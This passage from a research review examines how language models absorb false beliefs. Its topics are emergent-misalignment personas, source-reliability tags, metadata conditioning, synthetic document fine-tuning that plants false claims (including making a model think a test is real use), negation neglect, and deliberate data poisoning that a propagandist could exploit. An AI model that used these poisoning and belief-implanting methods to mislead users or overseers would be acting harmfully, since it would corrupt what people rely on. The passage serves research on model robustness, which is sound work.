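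Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the account explains, and *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that it doesn't predict how coherent the new persona will be. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tested whether a model would imitate mistakes it had learned to attribute to its own persona. The researchers trained Qwen3 on about 20,000 invented documents saying that Qwen3 holds a particular belief and that the belief is false. When a prompt told the model that it was Qwen3, it sometimes answered as if the belief were true, but much less often if the belief could hurt the user. The researchers had expected a stronger effect and regard this as a negative result.

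### Role-play and belief

If emergent misalignment only selected a character the model could already play, it should resemble ordinary role-play. Sturgeon and colleagues compared the two in Llama 3.3 70B, using the truth probe and the challenges described earlier. They also asked questions whose answers depended on the false statement, to see whether the model would reason from it.

| Training | Shift of false statements towards the true end of the probe's scale | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
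|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the voice of a historical figure | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| More intensive character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Narrow harmful data | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

In one exchange, a model playing Darwin asserted that light travels through the aether. When the user replied that many experts disagreed, it stayed in character but conceded that the subject was beyond its competence. A model with emergent misalignment claimed that Pol Pot's evacuation of Cambodia's cities had done no harm. When challenged the same way, it repeated the claim almost word for word. The misaligned Llama defended 56% of its false claims but only 35% of ordinary true ones, so it wasn't just stubborn in general. The original model defended true claims more often than false ones.

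Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play points the model to a character it already contains, whereas emergent misalignment partly changes its picture of the world. Giving the role-play models an equal amount of training didn't eliminate the difference. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 showed the same contrast on a smaller scale, with shifts of 0.04 and 0.15.

The rows of the table are not strictly comparable, though. The role-play models were tested on outdated science, and the misaligned models on statements about subjects such as atrocities and AI domination. The figure of 0.28 covers only statements that deny or excuse historical atrocities, which moved the most. Neutral statements hardly moved. Some statements also mix fact with approval, such as the claim that the evacuation was "perfectly reasonable", so a change in values could look like a change in beliefs. The role-play models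 also had a prompt that named their character. The prompt explains the odd answers, just as a classroom setting explains insecure code, and may have left the model's default speaker unchanged.

### Short to describe or easy to reach?

These results may mean that training favours a coherent character because one description covers many behaviours, much as simplicity bias favours a rule over a list. If a model already represents a thousand kinds of speaker, specifying one takes about 10 bits, however many behaviours that speaker has. A fault confined to code takes additional bits to specify that limit.

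But those 10 bits don't include the bits needed to describe the thousand speakers. The character may be easier to learn only because the model already learned it during pretraining. Soligo and Turner's comparison can't settle whether this is the reason, because it measures the size of the weight change from a model that had already learned many villains.

There is good evidence that pretraining builds such directions early. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy from saved versions of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and these early directions could still steer the finished chat model. Nadaf's directions came from an instruction-trained model, so they can't show which training stage created them.

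A better test would vary the pretraining data, as *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) did in a small artificial world where a model learned correct and misaligned versions of the same tasks. For an easy task, the misaligned version spread to about 15–18% of answers in other areas, regardless of how much of it was in the pretraining data. For a harder task, the spread seemed to depend on that amount. Ease of description might therefore be enough for simple behaviours to spread, while complicated ones might need a character that the model already learned in pretraining.

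All the evidence of a preference for whole characters comes from fine-tuning, where every answer has the same speaker. In pretraining, the text comes from millions of authors, and a character that is easy to learn does not necessarily get more than its share of the probability, as with the truthful persona.

The preferred character also doesn't have to be truthful. Fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice favours a character that gives harmful answers, and malice doesn't seem hard to learn. In OLMo 3, the direction for evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the direction for humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

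## Can a model learn which sources to learn from?

Most of the mechanisms so far concern what a model predicts in a particular context. For example, a model that infers that a speaker is reckless predicts reckless answers. In implicit meta-learning, two texts that the model predicts equally well differ in how much they change its answers to related questions. Similarly, someone who stops trusting a newspaper may remember its stories as well as before, but no longer rely on them when thinking about anything else.

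### Reliable and unreliable tags

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) produced this effect by giving 4,000 famous people aliases. Each alias is a random string, so Cleopatra might become "xyz". Some of the training texts are definitions, each made up of a tag, an alias and a name. The tag is another random string that stands in for a source. The other texts are questions and answers that use only the alias, such as one that asks what xyz did for a living and answers that she was a queen.

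Fine-tuning had two stages:

1. The model trained on definitions with two different tags, and on questions and answers about the same aliases. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers. Definitions with the unreliable tag never did. One might link "abc" to Socrates, for instance, although the answers placed abc in Britain.
2. The model trained on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, and on no questions about them.

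The researchers then asked questions about the new aliases. The answers from Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, fitted the definition more often when the definition had the reliable tag. In the paper's terms, the model had internalised those definitions more, meaning it treated their content as true when it later answered related questions.

The researchers describe the differences as small but significant. The gap was wider when they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias. They ran the experiment with 20 random seeds, each with new aliases, new tags and a new division of the people, so the spelling of a particular alias or tag can't explain the result. The training loss on the definitions was almost identical for the two tags, so the model had learned to predict both kinds of text about equally well.

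The second stage didn't reward this behaviour, because it contained no questions that the definitions could help answer. The difference must therefore come from the state of the network after the first stage. The behaviour is still a sensible generalisation, because if questions about the new aliases had followed the old pattern, a model that relied on the reliable tag would have predicted their answers better. Counting how often each claim appears could not have produced the difference, since every new alias had a definition and no other text to support or contradict it.

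### How far the effect extends

Among Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters. Smaller models may have learned too few facts for the first stage, which works only if the model can detect that Socrates didn't live in Britain. The larger GPT-Neo models and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 also showed the effect. On a harder set of questions about films, books and other creative works, only the largest GPT-Neo model showed it.

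The effect doesn't depend on pretraining on ordinary text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a tiny transformer from scratch on a puzzle in which aliases stood for numbers, and found a weak but statistically clear effect over 50 seeds. They also found it in an image-recognition network with 28.6 million parameters. With more training questions about each alias, the number-puzzle model answered nearly all the test questions, and the definitions stopped making a difference. A source's reputation may therefore matter mainly when the model has little other evidence about a fact.

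The effect was clear only when the person's name came last in the definition. This fits a known weakness called the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". The effect may therefore be inconsistent in ordinary prose, where names can appear anywhere in a sentence.

No source in real text is perfectly reliable, so the researchers also varied how often each tag was right. When the tags were uninformative, the model internalised definitions according to whether they agreed with the training answers. When the tags were 95% accurate, the tag mattered more than this agreement. The model internalised false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable tag, even though the training answers contradicted the false definitions and supported the true ones.

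One result remains unexplained. The second stage included some definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better on these than on definitions with the reliable tag. If the first stage had only taught it to discount the unreliable tag, it should have done equally well on both. The two-stage experiment therefore shows that the model favors a reliable source over an unreliable one, but it doesn't show that the model favors a reliable source over a new one. When the model trained on all the data in a single stage, it did do better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

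### Why would a tag change learning?

Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider two explanations, which may both be right. The first is gradient alignment, a version of the agreement between training examples that helps networks learn regular patterns. Let $g_d$ be the gradient of the loss on a definition and $g_q$ the gradient of the loss on a question about the same alias. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the definition changes the loss on the question by about

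$$-\eta\, g_d\cdot g_q.$$

The definition therefore helps with the question to the extent that their gradients point the same way. The researchers measured this for new aliases after the first stage, before the model had trained on them. The definition and question gradients were more similar in direction (higher cosine similarity) when the definition had the reliable tag.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because under the formula, alignment is almost the same thing as internalising. If training on a definition improves the answers, the gradients must be aligned, at least for small steps. It is harder to explain why the first stage aligns the gradients for one tag and not the other.

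The researchers suggest that the effect arises because gradient descent on small batches is known to favour regions where different batches have similar gradients. Aligning the gradients of unreliable definitions with those of their questions would raise the loss on the answers, so this tendency would mostly affect the reliable definitions. The effect weakened as batches grew and nearly disappeared when each batch contained almost all the data. But the model's overall accuracy also fell, so this result isn't conclusive.

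Measurements of distance gave a mixed answer. The squared distance between two gradients is

$$\|g_d-g_q\|^2=\|g_d\|^2+\|g_q\|^2-2\,g_d\cdot g_q,$$

so two long gradients can be far apart even if they point in similar directions. For the aliases from the first stage, the gradients were closer together under the reliable tag, as the explanation requires. For the new aliases, they were no closer and perhaps further apart, probably because definitions with the reliable tag produced longer gradients.

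The other explanation is selective retrieval: the network might store definitions with the two tags in slightly different places and learn to retrieve from only one of them when it answers questions. New definitions with the reliable tag would then be stored where the network already retrieves from. To test this, the researchers trained a linear probe on the model's activations while it answered questions. With the standard word order, the probe couldn't detect which tag an alias's definition had carried, or even whether the alias had a definition. The model is therefore unlikely to recall the tag when it answers and use it to decide whether to rely on the definition. It could still retrieve only from the place for reliable definitions and get noise when nothing is there, but then it is odd that the probe couldn't detect the noise.

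*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the result in more human terms, as an inference to the best explanation in which the model concludes from the answers that one source is reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider a similar reading, where the tags come to mean something like "is" and "is not". They tried fine-tuning on definitions that used those words. The model internalised the "is" definitions better when asked for names, but not when asked about attributes such as where the person lived. They find this reading insightful but don't consider it a proper explanation, because nobody could have used it to predict the results.

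### Newspapers against novels

*Formality is Favored* looked for preferences that models already have without added tags. The researchers invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting sets of details, covering birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. Five texts in one style gave the first set, and five in another style gave the second. The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on all of the texts, then compared the probabilities it assigned to two short statements, one for each version.

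| Styles compared | Cases won by the first style |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Scientific report and social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media and novel | 50.2% |
| Correct spelling and poor spelling | 59.5% |

Each side has a single version, so mass splitting can't produce these figures, and a model without a preference would score about 50%. As with pair accuracy in Krestnikov's experiments, a win rate doesn't measure how much more probable the winning version was. The averages also depend heavily on birth dates, where newspapers beat novels in 80.1% of cases. Without birth dates, newspapers won about 60% of cases against novels and 56% against social media.

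Newspapers still beat novels in 64.8% of cases when the test statements imitated a novel, so the preference doesn't come from a match between training style and test style. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, newspapers beat social media in 77.3% of cases, and the preference was weaker in smaller Pythia models. Two 7-billion-parameter Chinese models, tested on Chinese texts, favoured newspapers in 57.2% and 60.1% of cases.

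These models may treat formal text as more reliable, or formal text may just be easier to learn from. The novel-style templates surround each fact with decoration. One begins "Once upon a time" and has a city give birth to a person destined to make a mark. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 2 on one style at a time, with no conflicting information. It learned faster and became more accurate with newspaper style and scientific reports, as we would expect if formal texts are simply clearer.

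### Creating and reversing a preference

The paper favours an explanation based on trust, which it calls the consistency-driven feature preference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model detects which features tend to appear in texts that agree with the rest of the data, then learns more from texts with those features. For example, a newspaper report usually agrees with other texts, while a novel often doesn't.

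To test whether agreement can create a preference, the researchers invented two groups of newspapers and began each biography with a phrase attributing it to a newspaper from one of the groups. For some of the people described, the training data also included supporting texts in a neutral style that didn't name a newspaper. For the others, it contained just one biography from each group, and the two conflicted. The researchers measured the model's preference only on the second set.

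When the supporting texts were evenly divided, the model had no preference. When nine in ten agreed with the first group, it favoured that group for people who had no supporting texts. The preference grew during training and levelled off after about ten passes through the data. The model can also learn a preference from something less obvious than a name. The preference appeared even when all the biographies cited the same invented newspaper and the groups differed only in whether the volume number was below or above 1,000.

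The same method also changed preferences left by pretraining. The preference for newspaper style over novel style disappeared when the supporting texts were evenly divided, and reversed when they favored the novels nine to one.

Both biographies of a person in the second set appear equally often, so a predictor that only counted them would give each version a probability of one half. But the test statements are neutral, like the supporting texts. If nine in ten neutral texts about other people agreed with the first group, a predictor that generalises from them should give that group's version a probability of about 0.9. A model that predicts neutral text well must therefore prefer that version. This preference is also implicit source weighting, because the model gives one text about a person more weight than another.

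These experiments show that agreement with other texts can create or remove a preference in fine-tuning, but not that it created the preference for formal style in pretraining. The researchers say that they lacked the resources to test this by changing the pretraining data, and that results from synthetic biographies may not apply to real text.

### Source labels in pretraining

Real web pages already come with a label, namely their address, which developers usually remove before training. Several groups have tried leaving it in.

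Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested the idea on synthetic biographies. One-eighth of the training tokens came from useful biographies, with each person appearing 100 times. The rest were drawn from biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared during training, so the models could learn practically nothing about them. This low-value text reduced the amount of useful knowledge that GPT-2-style models stored by a factor of up to 20. Adding a special token to the start of every useful biography limited the reduction to a factor of two. When each person in the useful biographies appeared 300 times, there was no reduction with the token and a threefold reduction without it.

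Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that models can detect by themselves which web domains are rich in knowledge and learn from those first. Here, "rich in knowledge" means that facts are repeated often enough to be worth storing. The low-value biographies were as accurate as the useful ones but too rare to meet that standard. A website that tells the same myth on every page would also count as a good source. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that their own experiment was different, because a source there was useful when other texts agreed with it.

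Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 8 billion parameters on real web text in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. For the first 90% of training, they put the website's domain name before each document but didn't train the model to predict the name. They left the name out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks. Ordinary models averaged 55.7% when trained on 160 billion tokens and 56.7% when trained on 240 billion.

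The labels also affected what the finished model wrote. It answered 60.9% of a set of common-sense questions correctly when the address of a trivia site preceded each question, 53.6% with the address of the message board 4chan, and 54.7% with no address. This shows that the model had learned what sort of text each site contains and used the address, like other context, to infer the kind of author.

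The model did not necessarily learn more from the better sites. Replacing each domain name with a meaningless code gave the same average score, so the benefit comes from information about which documents belong together. Short topic labels written by another model worked almost as well, although they don't identify a source. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may prioritise useful groups of documents, or may just organise its knowledge better without distinguishing good groups from bad ones. They didn't test either hypothesis, but the success of topic labels fits the second at least as well as the first.

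The labels raised the TruthfulQA score from 35.2% to 38.5%, but the score also rose to 37.8% when Gao and colleagues trained an ordinary model on more text, or on text that a filter had selected for quality. The gain in truthfulness therefore doesn't settle whether a model can learn which sources to learn from.

### When labels don't help

Later work found that the benefit depends on which label is used. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Full web addresses helped, but only when the test prompts included five worked examples. Scores for educational quality didn't help, and adding them to the web addresses cancelled the benefit of the addresses. The researchers also failed to reproduce the gain that Gao and colleagues reported, possibly because they used different data and scored the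 benchmarks differently.

If models used labels to decide which documents deserve more weight, a quality score should be the most useful label of all. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, found that such scores do help if they are precise enough:

| Label before each document | Average score on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6% |
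| Quality score, in tenths of a point | 47.3% |
| Topic and format, fixed categories | 46.7% |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3% |
| Five meaningless tokens, the same every time | 47.1% |

The differences are small, and the researchers say they still don't know why labels work. The last row is the most interesting for unlabelled text because the five tokens carry no information about the document, yet the model came to attend to them differently depending on the document's quality. It didn't separate documents by topic or format in the same way. The model had therefore learned to detect something about quality from the text alone. However, "quality" here means educational value as rated by another model, and a well-written page can still be wrong.

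Labels can also weaken a model's ability to recognise a source without them. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained 12-layer transformers on strings from 32 artificial grammars. In one condition, half of the strings came with labels that fully identified the grammar. At test time, the models had to continue a string without any label:

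| Length of the prompt | Valid continuations, trained without labels | Valid continuations, trained with full labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 81% | 0% |
| 10 tokens | 83% | 74% |
| 25 tokens | 82% | 83% |
| 50 tokens | 83% | 82% |

A linear probe showed that this was because, after five tokens, the activations of the model trained with full labels contained almost no information about the grammar. Such a model probably has less need to work out the source from small clues, because a label often identifies it. The average loss on unlabelled text was about the same with and without labels in training, so the loss alone would not have revealed the problem.

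This makes it risky to draw conclusions about ordinary pretraining from experiments with labels. A model trained without labels has to infer the source from the text, and it may learn to do so better than a model trained with them.

### Does this happen in ordinary pretraining?

No one has shown that a model learns which sources to learn from during ordinary pretraining. The experiments with tags and supporting texts use fine-tuning on synthetic data, and the pretraining experiments add labels or special tokens. Krasheninnikov and colleagues list their use of toy datasets as a limitation and leave tests on realistic training data to future work.

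The preference for formal style is the closest thing to evidence that a model can learn which sources to learn from, because it came from pretraining without added tags and appeared in four different models. But models learn formal text faster even when no other text contradicts it, so the clarity of formal writing could explain the preference.

A more realistic test found that the credibility of sources made little difference. *Believe It or Not* fine-tuned models on thousands of synthetic documents that all supported the same false claim, then rewrote the documents so that the people and institutions in them were famous and credible, invented, or absent. The models adopted the claim to the same extent each time. Replacing technical language with everyday language somewhat reduced adoption on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. Making the documents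 consistent with each other and having them state the claim directly mattered much more.

This result is only limited evidence against learned trust, because none of the fine-tuning documents contradicted the others and the models didn't have to choose between a credible source and a doubtful one. A source's reputation may also add little when thousands of documents agree. Similarly, in the number-puzzle experiment, the definitions stopped mattering once the model had enough other evidence.

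Ordinary models encode some information about the reputation of sources. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that when documents in a prompt contradict each other, models tend to favor the more credible source. But this concerns how a model uses a prompt, with its parameters fixed. Learning more from credible sources during training is harder, and *The SMeL Test* (2025) helps explain why. Models rarely see two documents on the same subject together in training, so they can detect a contradiction only by comparing a text with the knowledge already in their parameters, which isn't neatly attributed to sources.

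A real source's credibility also depends on the claim, which *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes as a problem for an existing benchmark built on ratings of real news sites. In the tag experiments, by contrast, a source was equally reliable about everyone it defined. A model trained on the web would have to learn how reliable each source is on each subject, with much less evidence for each combination.

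### False claims in a trusted style

If ordinary training does teach models to favour certain sources, they will also favour false claims from those sources. The results of these experiments don't depend on which claims are true. The people in the conflicting biographies don't exist, and the models favoured the newspapers that agreed with most of the neutral texts. If most pages about a subject repeat a myth, a model could learn to rely on sites that repeat it and to discount sites that correct it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could poison a model this way, accidentally or deliberately.

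Style is also easy to copy. A hoax written in newspaper style would have the same advantage over an accurate social media post that newspaper style had in the biographies. Text in a prompt can mislead models in a similar way. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) tested eight models on trivia questions they could answer correctly. A note attributing a wrong answer to a "verified source" made seven of them change 45–88% of their answers.

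Better sources would not remove the danger, because a model learns to rely on a source only if that source is usually right. The few hoaxes in an encyclopaedia that is almost always accurate could therefore influence the model more than a gossip site's claims, even on subjects where the gossip site is right.

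## How readily do models absorb a falsehood told consistently?

A popular misconception is the closest thing in ordinary language to the single false rule in Krestnikov's mathematics corpora, because people who believe it all give the same wrong answer, often in nearly the same words.

Lin and colleagues built TruthfulQA in 2021 from questions that invite false answers based on common misconceptions. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The models included GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the largest were generally the least truthful, although larger models did better on most other language tasks. Lin and colleagues point out that we should expect this if models learn the false answers from their training text, because larger models fit that text better, including its misconceptions. But nobody counted how often the text repeated each misconception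 and how often it corrected it, so we can't tell from these scores whether the models gave misconceptions more or less probability than their share of the text.

Scores have since risen, mostly because of what developers do after pretraining. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's base model did only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5, and that training on human feedback then produced a large improvement. A few hundred true answers were enough to nearly double Alpaca's score, whereas Gao and colleagues gained less than three points by training a base model on more text. The benchmark is also a poor guide to the newest models, because its questions have been public for five years and the wording of its answers often reveals which are true. More recent experiments plant a falsehood and control how often the model sees it.

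### Planting one false claim

The usual way to teach a model a falsehood is synthetic document fine-tuning, in which the model trains on many varied documents that all assert it. Safety researchers use this method to give models false beliefs, such as the belief that they are being used by real users when they are being tested.

*Believe It or Not*, by Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), tests how deep such beliefs go. The researchers first wrote a several-paragraph description of a world in which a false claim is true. A language model then came up with types of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, and wrote and revised 40,000 of them, averaging about 500 tokens each. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on the mixture, using the same kind of loss as in pretraining. They did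 this separately for each of 24 claims.

They measured the depth of a belief in three ways:

- Generality: does the model use the claim in tasks that never mention it? A model that trained on documents saying that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write software for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- Robustness: does the model keep to the claim when a second model argues against it, or when a prompt warns that it has just been fine-tuned on something false?
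- Internal representation: do linear probes place the claim with true statements or with false ones?

A persuasive prompt without fine-tuning also led the model to use the claim in related tasks, but the model often gave it up under pressure. After fine-tuning, it held on to most claims. The warning lowered belief only slightly, and the model often defended the claim in debates by citing details from the invented world. Letting the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 reason for up to 1,200 tokens also made almost no difference. In one case, the model noted that 350°F was the common advice and still settled on 450°F.

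How well a claim survived depended on how plausible it was to begin with:

| Type of false claim | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Robust; the strictest probes couldn't tell these claims from true statements |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly robust; the strictest probes missed three of five |
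| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly robust, but the strictest probes detected them |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often collapsed under challenge, and the strictest probes detected them |

In their strictest test, Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true claims in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trained probes to tell the false claims from the true ones. Even if a probe can do this, the model doesn't necessarily disbelieve the false claims, because the probe can pick up other traces of training. One of these probes responded partly to how ordinary a statement seemed, and the synthetic documents contained more expressions of surprise than normal web text.

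*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) cautions that a planted belief could be role-play or could hold only in some contexts. The gravity claim is an example of the second problem, because the fine-tuned model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but could call the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

### Local and global consistency

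The gravity documents are locally consistent, meaning they agree with one another, but they aren't globally consistent, because they conflict with what the model has learned from everything else. If gravity followed an inverse cube law and Earth's year stayed the same length, Jupiter would take about 27 years to orbit the Sun, but many texts in the training data give the figure as about 12. A false claim about Dustin Johnson's career conflicts with far fewer other texts.

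Local consistency did far more than credible sources to make models absorb these claims, and realism also mattered little. Slocum and colleagues began with poor documents that contained unfilled placeholders instead of names. Making these documents more realistic helped much less than removing their contradictions. This is evidence against weighting by reliability, because a news article with a blank in place of the reporter's name is obviously suspect, yet the model learned from such texts almost as well as from more realistic ones.

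With the total held at 40,000, documents from a wider variety of writing prompts made the model much more likely to use the claim in indirect tasks, but made little difference to its answers to direct questions about the claim.

Global consistency seems to determine whether the belief lasts. Before fine-tuning, Slocum and colleagues measured the probability the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. On most tests, this probability explained about 60% of the variation in how well claims took hold. Less plausible claims also needed more text. Most claims began to take hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, but belief in the egregious ones was still growing beyond that.

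However, this probability doesn't separate global consistency from frequency. The inverse square law has many consequences, but it also appears in a huge number of texts. A claim about an event after the training data ends has no texts contradicting it. A useful test would compare two truths that appear equally often, one with many consequences and one with few, to see which is easier to overwrite. If the one with many consequences were harder to overwrite, global consistency would have an effect separate from frequency, as the old argument about entangled facts suggests.

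Even then, the model would be resisting the claim because of its content, not its source. A reader who caught a textbook getting gravity wrong would start to doubt its other chapters. Slocum and colleagues didn't test whether their models did anything similar.

### True and false versions together

In synthetic document fine-tuning, none of the new documents defend the truth. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) mixed true and false versions of 52 facts. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters in continued pretraining, in which developers update a finished model with new text. Each fact had one fixed false alternative, such as "tiger" for the fastest animal, and both versions appeared in styles ranging from social media posts to academic prose.

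| Share of texts with the false version | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, and up to about 64% |

According to the paper's abstract, the false version accounted for more than 55% of answers when its share was 50% or higher, but the detailed results support this only for shares of 90% and 100%.

Another 25–35% of answers were typically ambiguous. If we assume 30% were ambiguous and exclude them, the false version accounted for about 10% of the clear answers when it made up 10% of the texts, and about 43% when it made up half. This is close to frequency matching, with a small advantage for the truth that the original pretraining could easily explain. The comparison is rough because an ambiguous answer may hide a preference. The experiment also can't detect weighting by source, since the true and false versions were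 written in the same styles.

Models often kept their preference for a long stretch of training and then switched within a short one. When all the texts were false, a shift was visible after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. Early on, the models could produce fluent explanations for the false answers, such as that helium has four protons. Later they still gave the false answers, but their explanations became fragmented and repetitive.

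That breakdown suggests that the training damaged the models more generally. The texts covered only these 52 facts, and common-sense reasoning became much worse. A real update would contain far more varied text. Churina and colleagues also found that concrete, common facts shifted more than specialised ones, which is hard to reconcile with experiments by Slocum and colleagues in which basic knowledge resisted change. One possible reason is that the false answers Churina and colleagues used were close to the truth. One, for example, was that hockey players hit a rubber ball instead of a puck, and a sample news item made this plausible by describing a street hockey tournament, where players may really use a ball.

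### Labelling the claim as false

If models weighted texts by reliability, an explicit warning that a document is false should reduce what they learn from it. In 2026, Harry Mayne, Lev McKinney and colleagues tested this with six invented claims, including one that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They wrote documents that presented each claim as true, then added several sentences before and after each document saying the story was fabricated. They fine-tuned a 397-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model on one claim at a time and asked it 50 questions about each claim.

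| What the model received | Answers that treated the claim as true |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
| Documents with warnings, in the prompt | 15.3% |
| Fine-tuning on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Fine-tuning on documents without warnings | 92.4% |

The researchers call this negation neglect. The model interpreted the warnings correctly when they were in a prompt, but they had almost no effect on what it learned from the documents. Putting a warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim didn't prevent the effect, and neither did labeling the story as fiction or giving it a 3% chance of being true. The effect also appeared in GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5.

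Two changes did help. Adding the true version, such as the name of the real winner, reduced belief to 39.9%. Building the denial into the sentence itself, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", reduced it to 0% for one claim and 7% for another. The effect of built-in denial makes sense because the loss trains the model to predict whatever sentences a document contains, and a document with warnings still contains sentences in which Sheeran wins, while one that says he didn't win has none.

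But minimizing the loss doesn't require the model to accept the claim. It could learn to predict such sentences only after a warning, and to deny the claim elsewhere. To test whether a model could learn this, the researchers took the documents claiming that Vesuvius erupted in 2015 and added 150 question-and-answer pairs whose answers never supported the claim. A smaller Qwen model then learned to deny the eruption, and it predicted new documents exactly as well as a model trained without the extra pairs. When the researchers removed the pairs and continued training, the belief quickly came back. As with emergent misalignment, training produced the broader of two solutions that fit the documents equally well.

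Negation neglect is probably the clearest evidence against the idea that ordinary models already weight texts by reliability. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues conclude that any such mechanism either doesn't generalise widely or is weaker than we might expect. Their result doesn't contradict the tag experiments by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, because the model in those experiments first saw many cases in which one tag went with wrong definitions, while the model in the negation neglect experiments had no such history with the warnings.

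A model can learn what a label means if it sees the label with enough different facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 on documents about thousands of false facts, each starting with its fact in a special tag. They then put new false facts in the tag and asked simple questions about them. The model acted on the facts and presented them as its own knowledge 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. However, when a 27-billion-parameter model appeared to believe the facts, it usually remarked that the prompt was the source, which looks more like following an instruction than trusting a source. Warnings might likewise become effective if models saw them attached to many different claims, but the negation neglect researchers tried this on a small scale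 and got mixed to negative results.

We also don't know whether negation neglect happens in ordinary pretraining. One objection to the idea that it does is that models treat Harry Potter as fictional despite training on the novels, but they may have learned this from the many other texts that describe him as a fictional character. A claim invented for a fine-tuning experiment has no such texts to contradict it.

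### How far a planted belief spreads

A belief that fits into the rest of a model's knowledge should change related beliefs too. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* tested this in Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, using three egregiously false claims from earlier work on synthetic document fine-tuning. For each claim, the test included 20 statements it would make more likely and 20 that contradicted those statements. A linear probe scored each statement from 0 (false) to 1 (true) before and after fine-tuning.

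| Planted claim | Model | Change in the claim | Change in related statements | Change in their opposites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | 3B | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| | 8B | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| New dwarf planet found in 2024 | 3B | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| | 8B | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Results of sums depend on location | 3B | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| | 8B | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

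In the smaller model, related statements moved in the expected direction for all three claims, but unrelated statements moved as well. In the larger model, the belief spread clearly only for the mathematical claim. The dwarf planet claim is a poor test because the probe scored it at 0.94 and 0.85 before any training. The probe evidently measures something like plausibility, since the models couldn't have known of a planet that doesn't exist.

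Fine-tuning on false claims also narrowed the gap between obvious truths and obvious falsehoods, from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78 in the larger model. The essay attributes this to the falsehoods because training on travel-booking dialogues and ordinary conversations left the gap unchanged. But training on correct mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so a change of subject could explain much of the effect.

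Sutradhar and Roger found that fine-tuning Qwen 3 on a single false fact had another side effect. The model became worse at distinguishing real things from invented ones, such as a made-up mineral called orrenite. This may be because synthetic documents present many invented people and institutions as real. But the model did not come to accept all false claims. Words such as "false" and "wrong" still appeared in its internal activations when it processed other false facts, though not when it processed the one it was trained on.

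Slocum and colleagues saw wider effects in their 70-billion-parameter model, where the false law of gravity changed estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Churina and colleagues found that false beliefs learned in English only partly carried over to Russian, where the models more often gave ambiguous answers. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training on liberal or conservative conversations had less effect on questions further from the training topics, but still changed results on a test of gender bias.

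A planted belief therefore usually changes some of a model's related answers, but not all of them. This suits a propagandist, who needs readers to get one answer wrong and has little need for the model's other answers to follow from it.

### Propaganda in the training data

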